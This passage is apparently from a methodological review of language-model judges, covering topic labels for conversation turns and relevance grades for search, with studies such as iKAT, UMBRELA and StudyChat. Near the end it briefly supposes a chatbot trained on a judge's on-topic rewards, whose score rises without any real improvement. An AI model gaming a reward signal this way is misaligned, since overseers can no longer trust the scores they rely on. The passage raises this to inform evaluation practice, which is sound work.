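Topic breadth comes first because it changes the most labels. "Cycling", "commuting by bicycle" and "which bicycle Mara should buy" would each give a different on-topic rate for the same conversation. *When F1 Fails* (Coen, 2025) shows how much a mismatch in breadth can affect scores on a related task, finding the points where a dialogue changes topic. Across eight datasets, changing how readily a method declared a new topic affected its score more than replacing the method did. Even baselines that ignored the meaning of the words scored competitively if they produced about as many boundaries as the annotators had. A low score can therefore reflect nothing more than a difference in how finely the judge and the annotators divide topics.

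The length of the unit affects the labels in a similar way. The 30-second rule requires a topic to fill a tenth of a 5-minute piece but only a thirtieth of a 15-minute one, and longer pieces touch on more topics. For ICSI meetings with QMSum's topics, the share of pairs labelled "discussed" rose from 22% to 35% as the pieces grew from 5 to 15 minutes. GPT-4's precision for "discussed" rose from 0.40 to 0.55 because there were more discussed topics to find, even though its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.59.

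Smaller units avoid some of this mixing. Fan and colleagues themselves wanted labels for sentences or groups of sentences, since parts of a segment often have nothing to do with its topic. But shorter units depend more on the turns before them, and the researcher has to decide what counts as one utterance before labelling starts. If Mara uses one turn to say two sentences, one about her train being late and one about the folding bicycle costing too much, the sentences could get different labels.

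#### Where to cut a graded scale

Turning a graded answer into a yes or a no requires a cutoff, and the choice of cutoff can change the judge's scores as much as a new prompt would. Suppose the judge in the 100-utterance example had used the four-level scale and given the 80 on-topic utterances 50 threes, 18 twos, 8 ones and 4 zeros, and the 20 off-topic utterances 2 twos, 6 ones and 12 zeros.

| Scores counted as on-topic | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed agreement | Kappa |
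|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 88% | 0.59 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 86% | 0.63 |
| 3 only | 0.63 | 1.00 | 70% | 0.40 |

The top row uses Fan and colleagues' cut, which suits someone who wants to read everything about the bicycle and doesn't mind some digressions. Moving the cut up one level catches 6 more of the 20 digressions but loses 8 relevant utterances. Observed agreement goes down and kappa goes up, so you can't choose the cut from either score without some view of which error is worse. Like any change to the prompt, this choice should be made on the development set.

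The cutoff for the model's ratings also has to match the rule the annotators used. In the benchmark, the annotators' threshold is an amount of time, while GPT-4's is a degree of relevance. Under the annotators' rule, twenty seconds squarely on a topic count as not discussed, but GPT-4 could fairly call the same piece somewhat relevant. Asking both the same four-level question and applying the same cutoff to their answers would remove that source of disagreement.

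#### Greetings and procedure

Real conversations contain greetings, "can you hear me?" and "shall we move on?". Fan and colleagues avoided such talk in their spliced debates by deleting the first and last five minutes of each recording. Gruenstein and colleagues used separate labels for talk before and after the meeting proper and for technical difficulties. They removed these stretches before measuring agreement but kept discussion of the agenda.

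Separate labels are useful even if the final analysis needs only two classes. The Rainbow scheme for coding group work, reproduced in *Computer supported collaborative learning in a clerkship*, has one category for talk unrelated to the task, such as a chat about last night's party, and others for greetings and for managing the interaction. A researcher who keeps these categories separate can later count greetings as on-topic or off-topic and report how much this changes the on-topic rate. With a single off-topic label, changing the rule would mean relabelling every turn.

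#### Tangents that serve the topic

Researchers who study student group work have had the most trouble detecting when talk leaves the agenda. Gargroetzi, Chavez and colleagues (*Phi Delta Kappan*, 2019) describe a mathematics class of nine- and ten-year-olds. A boy called Gabe failed to persuade his table to work together, then began talking about the computer game Minecraft and announced that he had been the first to burn down the village. Once everyone was looking at him, he held out the basket of counting cubes and told them to put their tens in it, which they did. More than half of the off-task exchanges in that class were attempts to draw someone into the work, and only one in five was an attempt to avoid it.

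Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Talk and Thought*, cite earlier research by members of the same group for the view that there is no clear line between on-task and off-task talk. They add that nobody can reliably tell a helpful digression from a harmful one from a single utterance, so their labellers also considered the turns before and after it. In Gabe's case, there was no sign that the village had anything to do with arithmetic until he picked up the basket, so a labeller needs the later turns, which a live meeting moderator would not have.

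For most studies of what people talk about, it is more practical to label a turn by its content than by its function. Gabe's village is then off-topic, however useful it was. This makes the label easier to apply, but the off-topic rate doesn't measure wasted time. Measuring that requires a second label for what the digression did.

Speakers may also disagree with the researcher's definition of off-topic talk. In *When Youth Enter The Chat* (Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 labelled sentences from a mathematics class of 13- and 14-year-olds. The written definition of off-task was talk "not pertaining to the assigned task and how to engage with it". A student called Ximena, who was stuck on a division problem, said maths made her angry, and the model labelled this off-task. She objected that she had been talking about maths, "but not in a good way".

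The model's label is defensible under the written definition, since being angry at maths is not part of the assigned problem. Ximena was using a broader topic, maths in general, and rewording the prompt could not satisfy both her and the codebook. Santos-Deonizio and colleagues conclude that students should help decide what the labels mean. This conclusion is persuasive when the label will be used to judge the students. It matters less when a researcher only wants to find the passages about division, although Ximena's objection would still usefully show that "off-task" is ambiguous.

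#### Turns that are partly relevant

A turn with both relevant and irrelevant content needs a threshold. NIST's rule for documents is the most inclusive, since any relevant piece is enough. The 30-second rule sets a minimum amount. Mim, Aeron and colleagues (2025) used a third rule in *From Words to Wisdom* to label engineering students' homework discussions. If a turn showed signs of both learning and merely finishing the assignment, annotators chose whichever was predominant, or "uncertain" if they couldn't tell. The same rule would work for on-topic and off-topic content, but somebody must decide whether to include the uncertain turns in the agreement score. Leaving them out makes the score higher and less informative.

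For Mara's conversation, a usable definition might read: "An utterance is on-topic if any full clause in it, read with the earlier turns, helps to compare, choose or pay for a bicycle. Arranging a visit to the shop is on-topic. Greetings and remarks about the phone line are off-topic. A story about someone else's bicycle is on-topic only if the speaker connects it to Mara's choice." Another study could reverse any of these rules, as long as its labellers and judge use the same ones.

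### How newer models do

GPT-5.1's off-task labels are the closest recent comparison for on-topic labels on single utterances. Santos-Deonizio and colleagues had current and former teachers label five transcripts totalling 41,196 sentences. They gave the model each definition with three examples and three counterexamples, and asked for a yes or no. F1 for the off-task class rose from 0.76 to 0.82 (recall 0.92, precision 0.73) after they revised the definitions and corrected inconsistent human labels.

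The model found nearly all the off-task talk but marked about 25% more sentences as off-task than the teachers had (0.92 divided by 0.73). GPT-4 tended to err the other way in the meetings, so a researcher can't assume that a judge will always label too much as on-topic. The 0.82 is a development-set score, and part of the improvement came from changing the reference labels.

Mim and colleagues had much worse results with older and smaller models. They labelled each turn as building knowledge, completing the task, uncertain, or "other", which covered talk about anything except the assigned problem. Their best setup, with the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, found only 22% of the "other" turns. The model's size is not the only possible reason, because it had to choose among four labels instead of answering one question about off-task talk. The human labels were also not very reliable. The two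 annotators' kappa was 0.45 across the four labels, and in 133 cases one chose "completing the task" where the other chose "other". The same annotator chose "completing the task" in 125 of those cases, so the two apparently had different ideas of what counted as part of the homework.

Liu and colleagues report higher agreement, with kappas of 0.72 to 0.85 between people and 0.69 to 0.75 between people and GPT-4o. But each kappa covers a whole set of labels, and off-task is only one of eleven types of utterance in one set. If off-task turns were rare, a judge could miss most of them and still score well.

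Newer models can detect an abrupt change of subject almost perfectly. Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Continuity*, joined the openings of unrelated conversations and asked ten models whether each user message switched to a new topic or continued the current one. On factual questions and answers, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached an F1 of 0.97 for switches, and GPT-4o reached 0.70. On personal chat, where a new subject is less obvious from the words, o3 fell to 0.76, and the much smaller GPT-4o mini did better, at 0.81. Adding a phrase such as "switching gears" raised o3's score on the chats to 0.86. Most models were also more likely to miss a switch that came late in a conversation.

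A switch label differs slightly from an on-topic label. When Jonas returns from the football match to the folding bicycle, he switches topic but is on-topic again. The scores are also probably higher than they would be on natural conversation. Sinha and colleagues spliced conversations together because natural switches are rare and ambiguous and annotators disagree about them, so the test leaves out the cases that people find hard. The difference can be large. GPT-4's kappa was 0.88 on the spliced debates, but 0.53 or 0.34 on real research meetings, depending on whose topics it was scored against.

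## Judging relevance in conversational search

Each meeting in Fan and colleagues' benchmark had a fixed list of topics. In conversational search, a user makes a series of requests to a search assistant. Each request sets a new topic, and the judge labels the passages that the search system retrieves in reply. Search researchers have compared tens of thousands of machine and human labels but still disagree about whether machine labels can replace human ones.

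Suppose Mara asks an assistant which folding bicycles fit under a train seat, then asks, "How much do they weigh?" The assessor needs the earlier turn to know what "they" refers to. A passage that lists the weights of folding bicycles is relevant. A history of the folding bicycle is about the right subject but isn't relevant, because it doesn't answer her question. Labelling the turn is easier, because Mara's second question is on-topic whatever the system retrieves. Agreement scores from search studies therefore don't reliably predict agreement on on-topic labels. The studies are more useful for showing the consequences of a judge's errors.

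Two of the papers use a collection from TREC's Interactive Knowledge Assistance Track (iKAT). The 2023 collection has 36 conversations on 21 subjects, with about ten facts about the user for each conversation, according to *Investigating LLM Variability in Personalized Conversational Information Retrieval* (2025). The organisers pooled the top ten passages from each of 28 search systems. NIST assessors then graded about 26,000 request-passage pairs from 0 (fails to meet the user's need) to 4 (fully meets it). A passage graded 2 or higher counts as relevant.

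### Prompts and errors on the iKAT collection

Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?*, had ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 Turbo model) grade the same pairs. They told the model that it was a search quality rater, gave it the facts about the user, the request and the passage, and asked for a grade on the assessors' scale, where a grade below 2 means not relevant. The one-shot version of the prompt also includes one example graded 4, the ideal answer that the organisers supplied for that turn. The two-shot version includes a relevant and a non-relevant passage, both picked at random.

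They also fine-tuned Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 3,852 of the human grades. The test used 917 other pairs, about half of them relevant. The ChatGPT prompt with one example did better than the other ChatGPT prompts, with a kappa of 0.54 for relevant against non-relevant, compared with 0.49 with no example and 0.45 with two.

| | One-shot ChatGPT | Fine-tuned Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
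| Kappa, relevant or not | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Kappa, five grades | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Non-relevant passages called relevant | 130 of 449 | 65 of 449 |
| Relevant passages called non-relevant | 79 of 468 | 59 of 468 |

ChatGPT errs more often towards "relevant", while Llama's errors are split almost evenly between the two directions. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues suspect that the single positive example in the prompt caused ChatGPT's imbalance. They may be right, but they give error counts only for their best prompt, so readers can't tell whether ChatGPT was any stricter without the example.

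The low kappa for five grades comes largely from ChatGPT's use of the top grade. ChatGPT gave a 4 to 222 passages, while the assessors gave a 4 to only 23. In 179 of the 222 cases the assessors had given a 2 or a 3, so the disagreement in those cases disappears if 2, 3 and 4 all count as relevant. Those disagreements don't affect a researcher who needs only yes-or-no labels, and a poor score on the graded scale doesn't show that the yes-or-no labels are poor.

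The kappa of 0.54 applies to a balanced test set, which the researchers built by randomly removing more than 20,000 non-relevant pairs. On the full collection, where only about 11% of pairs are relevant, the same prompt had a kappa of 0.27. The smaller share of relevant pairs explains the drop. ChatGPT had a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.71 on the test set, and a judge with those rates would have a kappa of 0.28 on a collection that is 11% relevant. Only about a quarter of its "relevant" labels would be correct, because it would mislabel 29% of the non-relevant passages, and these would outnumber all the relevant ones. By the same calculation, the fine-tuned Llama's kappa would fall from 0.73 to about 0.50.

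Another reason for caution about the fine-tuned model is that every request in the test set also appeared in its training data, with different passages, so it had been trained on what the assessors accepted as an answer to each one. An older Llama model, fine-tuned on human labels from a different search collection, reached a kappa of 0.39 on the same test. The older model was also weaker in other ways and didn't get the facts about the user, so the gap isn't all due to the training data. But someone who fine-tunes a judge on one set of topics shouldn't expect the 0.73 on new ones.

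### Why the better labeller need not rank systems better

Search researchers mostly use relevance labels to find out which search system is best. To check machine labels, they score every system once with the human labels and once with the machine labels, then compare the two rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of system pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that appear in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

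A judge can make many errors and still rank systems correctly if its errors affect every system alike. Suppose systems A, B and C each return ten passages, of which 8, 6 and 4 are relevant. A lenient judge accepts all the relevant passages and half of the irrelevant ones, so it counts 9, 8 and 7 and the ranking is unchanged. A stricter judge's only errors are to reject three of system A's relevant passages because they are written in an unusual style, so it counts 5, 6 and 4 and wrongly ranks B above A.

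| | System A | System B | System C | Errors in 30 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly relevant | 8 | 6 | 4 | | |
| Lenient judge's count | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0.55 |
| Stricter judge's count | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |

The stricter judge makes half as many errors as the lenient judge and has a much higher kappa, but it ranks the best system second. The lenient judge ranks the systems in the correct order.

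Something like this happened on iKAT, where the fine-tuned Llama had a much higher kappa than one-shot ChatGPT but was no better at ranking systems. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues ranked the 28 systems by eight measures of search quality. ChatGPT's ranking was closer to the human one than Llama's on seven measures and equally close on the other. The differences were small, so they don't show that ChatGPT ranks systems better. On nDCG@5, which rewards a system for putting relevant passages near the top of its first five results, tau was 0.78 for ChatGPT and 0.75 for Llama, a difference of about five pairs of systems out of 378.

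A follow-up, *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues, 2025), added a second collection and more models. This time, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 beat GPT-3.5 on both kappa and tau. On iKAT, Flan-T5, a much smaller fine-tuned model, had a lower kappa than Llama (0.52 against 0.72) but a higher tau (0.89 against 0.84).

The follow-up also tested the effect of showing the judge the earlier conversation. Each request in these collections comes with a version that a person has rewritten to make sense alone, such as "How much do folding bicycles weigh?" Adding the earlier turns to the rewritten request raised GPT-3.5's kappa on the whole iKAT collection from 0.24 to 0.27, but lowered tau from 0.86 to 0.63, which increased the number of pairs of systems in the wrong order from about 26 to about 70. On the other collection tau hardly changed.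 The study doesn't explain the drop. The drop isn't a reason to hide earlier turns from an on-topic judge, because nobody has rewritten Mara's "Yes, that one" to make sense alone.

Lenient labels distort rankings most when a model labels passages for only some of the systems. A new search system retrieves passages that no assessor has seen, and these are usually counted as non-relevant. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues simulated this by deleting the labels for passages that only one system had found and having a model replace them. With ChatGPT, the more labels a system was missing, the further it moved from its true rank, because it alone benefited from the lenient labels. They advise relabelling the whole collection with ChatGPT instead of mixing its labels with human ones.

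A version of Llama that was prompted but not fine-tuned kept new systems close to their true rank, however many gaps there were in the labels. The 2025 study attributes this to Llama's better agreement with people, but its figures don't support that. Only the fine-tuned Llama agreed well with people, while the prompted version had a kappa of at most 0.06 on the whole of iKAT.

### The case for replacing assessors

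Human judgements are expensive because a typical TREC task needs about six trained contractors for two to four weeks. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to reassess the systems from an earlier TREC task. Its ranking of the systems correlated with the human one with a tau of 0.86, but they concluded that models could help assessors but might not be ready to replace them.

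The strongest evidence for replacement came from TREC's 2024 task on retrieval-augmented generation, in which systems find passages for a language model to use in writing an answer. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) used this task to test UMBRELA, an open reproduction of the relevance judge that Microsoft built for Bing. UMBRELA prompts GPT-4o to grade a passage from 0 to 3. Research teams had submitted 77 runs, each containing one system's results for all 301 requests, with up to 100 passages per request.

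The trial compared four ways of judging passages. UMBRELA graded all the passages in one, and NIST's assessors graded them all in another. In the other two, UMBRELA either filtered out passages before people judged the rest or proposed grades for people to correct. On the 27 requests that assessors judged entirely by hand, the ranking of runs based on UMBRELA's grades had a tau of 0.89 with the ranking based on human grades. The two methods that combined UMBRELA with human judgment did not bring the ranking any closer to the fully manual one. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's labels "can replace fully manual judgments" for measuring how well whole runs perform.

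The requests were new, so GPT-4o could not have memorised the answers from earlier test collections. But the claim covers only averages over many requests. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) notes that the correlations were lower for single requests. UMBRELA also tended to grade passages higher than the assessors did, partly because it drew inferences that a person would think unwarranted.

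The contrast between labels and rankings is as clear for UMBRELA as for ChatGPT on iKAT. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compared UMBRELA with human assessors on five years of another TREC task. Kappa for the labels was 0.42 to 0.50, while tau for the rankings was 0.85 to 0.95 on one common measure of search quality and 0.77 to 0.87 on another.

### Whether a judge caps what can be measured

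In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Ian Soboroff (2024) of NIST, who also co-authored the UMBRELA trial, argues on principle against replacing human judges with language models. He observes that a search system and a relevance judge do the same job, since both predict which documents are relevant, so anyone who trusted a model as a judge could simply use it as the search system.

If the model's labels are the answer key, a system gets a perfect score by ranking every document the model labelled relevant above all the others. A better system would find relevant documents that the model had wrongly rejected, and it would lose marks for each one. Soboroff concludes that a new and better model will look worse than the old model whose labels form the answer key.

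Soboroff accepts that human labels impose a ceiling too. A second assessor, scored against the first as if they were a search system, would also fall short of a perfect score, and he regards reports of superhuman scores on such tests as measurement error. He argues that human performance is still the right ideal because people are the ones who need the information. Ellen Voorhees found in the 1990s that although assessors often disagree about documents, the ranking of systems stays fairly stable whichever assessor's labels are used. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) discusses this result alongside the newer work on models.

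The ceiling argument is valid, but it proves less than the title of Soboroff's article suggests. Although no system can score higher than the answer key, the key can still rank weaker systems correctly, and UMBRELA's tau of 0.89 is good evidence that it usually does. Ranking errors should appear among systems that are about as good as the judge.

Soboroff does allow a model to produce the relevance labels used for scoring if it has more information about relevance than the systems being scored, for instance from fine-tuning on human labels for the same requests. The fine-tuned Llama on iKAT meets that condition. Soboroff also thinks a model might help check for assessors' mistakes or produce rough labels for training a search system.

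### Whether the judge favours systems like itself

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, looked at the top of the UMBRELA rankings. Very bad systems are easy for any judge to rank, so including a few of them raises tau. Tau was about 0.85 among the best 60 systems but 0.51 among the best 20, where the UMBRELA and human rankings differed on the order of roughly one pair in four. The system that UMBRELA ranked first was fifth in the human ranking. These differences matter because researchers mostly use these collections to show that a new system beats the best existing ones.

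Some of that disagreement is noise, as Clarke and Dietz say. The trial had only 27 requests and gave no error bars. Two groups of human assessors would also disagree more about systems that are nearly equal, but the trial had no second group to show how much more. On iKAT, ChatGPT and the assessors ranked the ten best systems in exactly the same order on nDCG@5. So the drop to 0.51 is a reason not to rely on UMBRELA to compare nearly equal systems, but it doesn't establish that people would do much better.

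Their evidence about circularity, where the same model helps to build a system and then scores it, is harder to dismiss. Clarke's team entered a run designed to exploit automatic scoring. They pooled passages from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o judge them, and ranked them by its judgments. The run came 5th when UMBRELA did the scoring and 28th when human assessors did.

Organisers who use UMBRELA could ban such tricks, but a rule against grading passages with a model would also exclude some of the best systems. Honest teams have good reason to grade passages this way, because it is a good way to search. Another of the team's runs used a model's relevance grades to reorder the results of the organisers' baseline system, and it rose from 9th place to 4th with the human assessors.

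Clarke and Dietz then simulated every system doing this by reordering each system's results with UMBRELA's own labels and scoring them again. The systems scored higher on human judgements, but tau between the human and UMBRELA rankings fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and to −0.40 among the top five. Twelve systems had near-perfect scores above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels, but scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels.

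The −0.40 comes from only ten pairs of systems, seven of them in the wrong order. The simulation is also an extreme case, because every system had access to the exact labels used to score it. The inflated scores are more convincing. They show that a judge can rate search as almost perfect where people see plenty of room for improvement.

Meng and colleagues tested a less extreme case with eight re-rankers, models that search systems use to reorder their first results. They had each one score all eight, along with a simple keyword search. Each judge tended to score itself and its own model family highest. The 7-billion-parameter version of RankLLaMA put itself first and the 13-billion version second, and the larger version did the reverse. Judges from two of the three families also placed the third family far down, sometimes close to keyword search.

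The human labels here are also incomplete. Assessors never saw 15% to 24% of the top ten results from the third family's 7-billion-parameter model, and the scoring counts those passages as non-relevant. People might have rated that family higher if they had read its results. But this can't explain why each of RankLLaMA's two versions rates its own results more favourably.

### The dispute in 2026

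Clarke and Dietz kept their conclusion when they revised their paper in January 2026, and newer results offer some support to both sides. TREC's 2025 task on retrieval-augmented generation included a contest for relevance judges, in which five groups entered 36 runs. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that the best runs matched the human assessors with "agreement fractions" of only 0.30 to 0.34. These fractions are not kappas, so they can't be compared directly with UMBRELA's kappas.

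Rankings are usually, but not always, easier to reproduce than labels. The organisers of another 2025 task, on tools that help readers decide whether to trust a news story, built a judge from the assessors' instructions and labelled examples. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) reports that the judge's ranking had a tau of 0.87 with the human ranking on one part of the task and 0.68 on the other.

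How well a judge's labels rank search systems also depends on the measure of search quality, so a claim that they rank systems well is incomplete unless it names the measure. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of Brazilian legal search, found machine labels good enough to rank systems on measures that reward putting relevant documents first, but inadequate on measures that only count the relevant documents in the top ten. In *TRUE* (Dewan, Liu and Shah, 2025), a judge with a detailed rubric matched the human ranking almost perfectly on one measure (a rank correlation of 0.96) and poorly on another (0.34), using the same labels on the same collection. Its kappa for those labels was 0.39 at best.

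*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) aims to let the model label the passages it is confident about and send the rest to people. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, measuring confidence as the probability each model assigned to its own answer. For yes-or-no labels, that probability averaged above 95% whether the answer was right or wrong. All four models also labelled too many passages relevant. Larger models may do better, but a researcher who plans to accept a model's confident labels should first check a sample of them by hand.

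Most of these studies used models that are now old, and a current model would probably agree with assessors more often. That would raise Soboroff's ceiling but not remove it. It would do little to reduce circularity, because developers will build their search systems with current models too. The defensible position at the end of 2026 is to use machine labels to separate clearly better systems from clearly worse ones, and human labels to compare systems that perform similarly and to evaluate any system that shares a model with the judge.

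### What carries over to labelling conversation turns

The main argument for machine labels, that they rank search systems well, does not carry over to a study that reports an on-topic rate. Errors that affect all systems alike cancel out in a ranking but not in a percentage. One-shot ChatGPT's labels rank the search systems well, but with the error rates from the balanced test, it would call about 35% of the iKAT passages relevant, when assessors found 11%.

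The argument does help with comparisons between teams or between months, for the same reason that the growth in non-work ChatGPT messages was more reliable than their estimated share. But a comparison can mislead if the judge makes more errors on one group, like the stricter judge that scored system A lower for its style. One team may use jargon or half-sentences that the judge mislabels. The hand-labelled set should therefore include utterances from every group in the comparison, and the judge's errors should be counted separately for each group.

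The findings from the experiments with missing labels apply almost unchanged to on-topic labels. If a researcher has hand labels for the January meetings and runs a lenient judge on the February ones, the on-topic rate will appear to rise even if the true rate stayed the same. Running the judge on both months avoids this, and the researcher can then check the judge against the January hand labels.

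Soboroff's ceiling applies whenever a model writes the reference labels. The judge in the 100-utterance example disagreed with people on 12 utterances. If a researcher used that judge's labels to choose a new judge, a candidate that matched people on every utterance would score 88%, and an exact copy of the old judge would score 100%. This can happen unnoticed when someone saves time by having a strong model label the development set.

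Circularity is less of a concern for conversations between people. Mara and Jonas don't choose their words to get a good label from the judge, and no model helped write them. It becomes a concern when one speaker is a chatbot. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) cites an experiment in which model judges favoured search systems built on language models but showed no systematic bias about text that a model had written. That is mildly reassuring for a researcher who only wants to label a chatbot's turns. The concern is more serious when a company trains its chatbot to stay on topic by rewarding replies that a judge labels on-topic. The judge's on-topic rate will then rise whether or not people would notice any improvement, and the company can't tell whether they would from a kappa measured before the training. It would need people to label new replies from the trained chatbot.

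## Revising the instructions: StudyChat and other small development sets

Revising a judge's instructions usually raises its agreement with people on the development set, partly because the instructions improve and partly because they become fitted to the few dozen utterances in that set.

### The revision loop

Suppose the 100-utterance example is the development set. The judge and the people disagree on 12 utterances: 8 that only the judge labels on-topic and 4 that only the people do. The researcher reads all 12 with the turns before them, along with the judge's explanations if the prompt asks for any, to find the cause of each disagreement.

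Three of the 8 might be complaints about Mara's train. The definition excludes these, so the researcher needs to state that rule more plainly in the prompt or add an example. Two others might be questions about where Mara would lock a bicycle at work. The definition doesn't settle whether these help her choose, so the researcher has to decide, add a sentence to the definition and recheck every existing label against it. Another might be "Yes, that one", which a labeller marked off-topic after overlooking the question before it. The judge was right in that case, so only the human label should change.

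If the researcher rechecks only the human labels that the judge disagrees with, every correction raises agreement, while mistakes that the judge shares stay in the reference labels. The researcher can roughly estimate how many shared mistakes there are by also rechecking some of the agreed utterances without looking at the judge's label.

The researcher then makes only one change, since with two it would be unclear which had helped, and reruns the judge on all 100 utterances, not just the 12. A new rule that train talk is off-topic could correct the labels on the three complaints but make the judge mislabel Jonas's remark that the folding bicycle fits under a train seat. A gain of one or two utterances may not be a real improvement, because a judge can change a few labels between runs of the same prompt.

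Fang and colleagues recommend setting a target for agreement before the first run, based on how the labels will be used. More errors are acceptable in a rough comparison between two large groups of meetings than in a search for every mention of a bicycle. With a target, the researcher also knows when to stop revising. The examples in the prompt shouldn't come from the utterances used for scoring, because the prompt would then give the judge some of the answers.

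### StudyChat

McNichols, Ikram and Lan (2026) followed this loop in *The StudyChat Dataset* and then tested the result on new data. They recorded 16,851 messages that 203 students sent to a chatbot while working on programming assignments for a university course on artificial intelligence. Each message needed one of 8 broad labels for its purpose, such as writing, editing or conceptual questions, and one of 31 specific labels. The broad label "Off Topic" covers chit-chat, greetings and thanks.

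The researchers drafted labelling instructions from a sample of 150 messages, and a research assistant labelled the same 150 independently. They looked for sources of disagreement and revised the scheme and instructions until the two labellers' kappa reached 0.91 on the broad labels. Two more people then labelled those 150 messages from the final instructions. All four people went on to label 154 new messages without further discussion. GPT-4.1 also labelled the new messages, using a prompt that contained the labelling instructions, the assignment and the whole conversation up to the message being labelled.

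| Messages | Labellers compared | Kappa, broad labels | Kappa, specific labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 150 | The two people who took part in the revision | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| First 150 | All four people | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 154 new | All four people | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 154 new | GPT-4.1 and the people | 0.58 | 0.49 |

On the new messages, people agreed with one another no better than GPT-4.1 agreed with them, at least on the broad labels, so its 0.58 doesn't show that the model was far worse than people. The earlier 0.91 is agreement between two people on the messages they had used to settle the rules. The drop from 0.91 to 0.58 came from instructions overfitted to the first two labellers and the first 150 messages, and from harder cases among the new messages.

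The second row helps to separate these causes. If the 0.74 is an average over the six possible pairs of labellers, and the first pair kept its 0.91, then the five pairs that include a newcomer averaged about 0.71. The messages hadn't changed, so the drop reflects what the first two labellers had learned from their discussions but not written down, as with Tai and Li's summit codebook. A model couldn't draw on those discussions either, so 0.71 was a more realistic expectation for it than 0.91, even before anyone sampled new messages.

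The rest of the drop, from 0.71 to 0.58, came with the new messages. McNichols and colleagues attribute it to ambiguous messages that fit several labels. That is plausible, but a message can also be ambiguous because no rule yet covers it, so it is hard to tell whether the new messages were harder or the rules were overfitted to the old ones. On the specific labels, pairs that included a newcomer averaged about 0.53 on the old messages and all four people averaged 0.54 on the new ones, so the whole fall there seems to have come from the change of labellers.

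Before spending anything on a model, a researcher can test the instructions at little cost on somebody who didn't help write them. If that person can't reproduce the labels, more work on the prompt is unlikely to help.

These kappas are poor evidence about off-topic messages in particular. GPT-4.1 labelled only 250 of the 16,851 messages Off Topic, about 1.5%, so a typical sample of 154 would contain two or three.

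### Criteria drift

The loop so far assumes that the researcher knows what they mean by on-topic and only has to express it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who build software with language models discover that they didn't fully know their own criteria for good output. The participants used EvalGen, a tool for writing automatic checks on a model's output. They graded outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen picked the checks that best matched their grades. They were offered a task in which a model extracted the names of well-known people and things from tweets.

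Two participants at first failed any output with an extracted item that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they decided it was enough if most items were proper nouns. Others added rules when they met a new kind of mistake, and some went back to change earlier grades. One participant said of a rule about hashtags, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call this pattern criteria drift, because people need criteria to grade outputs but change those criteria as they grade.

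Another participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they thought acceptable, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. Labellers should usually be consistent, but here the participant was applying a rule they no longer believed in.

The study was small, and its participants had up to 40 minutes to invent criteria for a task most of them had just been given. The criteria of a researcher who has thought about a topic for months should drift less. But few people writing a definition for Mara's conversation would think of bicycle locks until one came up, so some drift is normal and a researcher should plan for it.

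The easiest precaution is to read some utterances before writing the definition. One EvalGen participant wished the tool had made everyone look at 20 outputs first. When the definition changes later, the whole development set needs relabelling under the new version. Otherwise a judge that follows the new rule correctly will disagree with labels made under the old one, and the researcher may revise the prompt to fix an error the judge didn't make.

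The held-out set needs labels made under the final definition. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), participants first refined the instructions for a model that moderates online posts, then labelled 20 separate posts as acceptable or problematic, so their labels reflected the final policy. The researchers made 8 of these posts deliberately borderline, which is a sensible way to test a definition. With only 20 posts, though, each one moves the score by five percentage points.

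Labelling the held-out set may reveal a kind of utterance that nobody had considered. The researcher can leave the definition alone and report the gap, as McNichols and colleagues in effect did with their ambiguous messages. If they amend the definition instead, the utterances that prompted the change become development data, and the new version needs to be tested on new data.

### What rewording the prompt does

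Once the definition is settled, researchers can still change how they put the question to the model. Bavaresco and colleagues tested a common suggestion, asking the model to reason step by step, with nine models on their JUDGE-BENCH collection of 20 datasets and found no consistent benefit. The kappa for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, rose from 0.46 to 0.92 on a dataset of deliberately misleading answers to instructions but fell from 0.25 to 0.03 on a dataset of reasoning about everyday situations.

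Other changes were no more dependable. Bavaresco and colleagues also tried worked examples and paraphrased instructions on three datasets where the models had done badly. On one of these, where experts had labelled whether conversations were safe, a longer explanation of what "safe" means lowered Llama's kappa from −0.13 to −0.36. The models date from 2024, and the sizes of these effects may not hold for current ones. Such a change is still worth testing on the development set, and worth keeping only if the gain is larger than reruns of the same prompt would produce. A request for reasons may be worth keeping even if agreement stays the same, because the explanations help with diagnosis.

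Splitting a task into separate questions doesn't reliably help either. In *WHoW*, Chen, Frermann and Lau (2024) had GPT-4o label moderators' sentences in broadcast discussions by motive, function and addressee. Its labels agreed slightly better with human labels on average when a single prompt asked for all of them than when the task was split across five prompts, with an alpha of 0.51 against 0.46.

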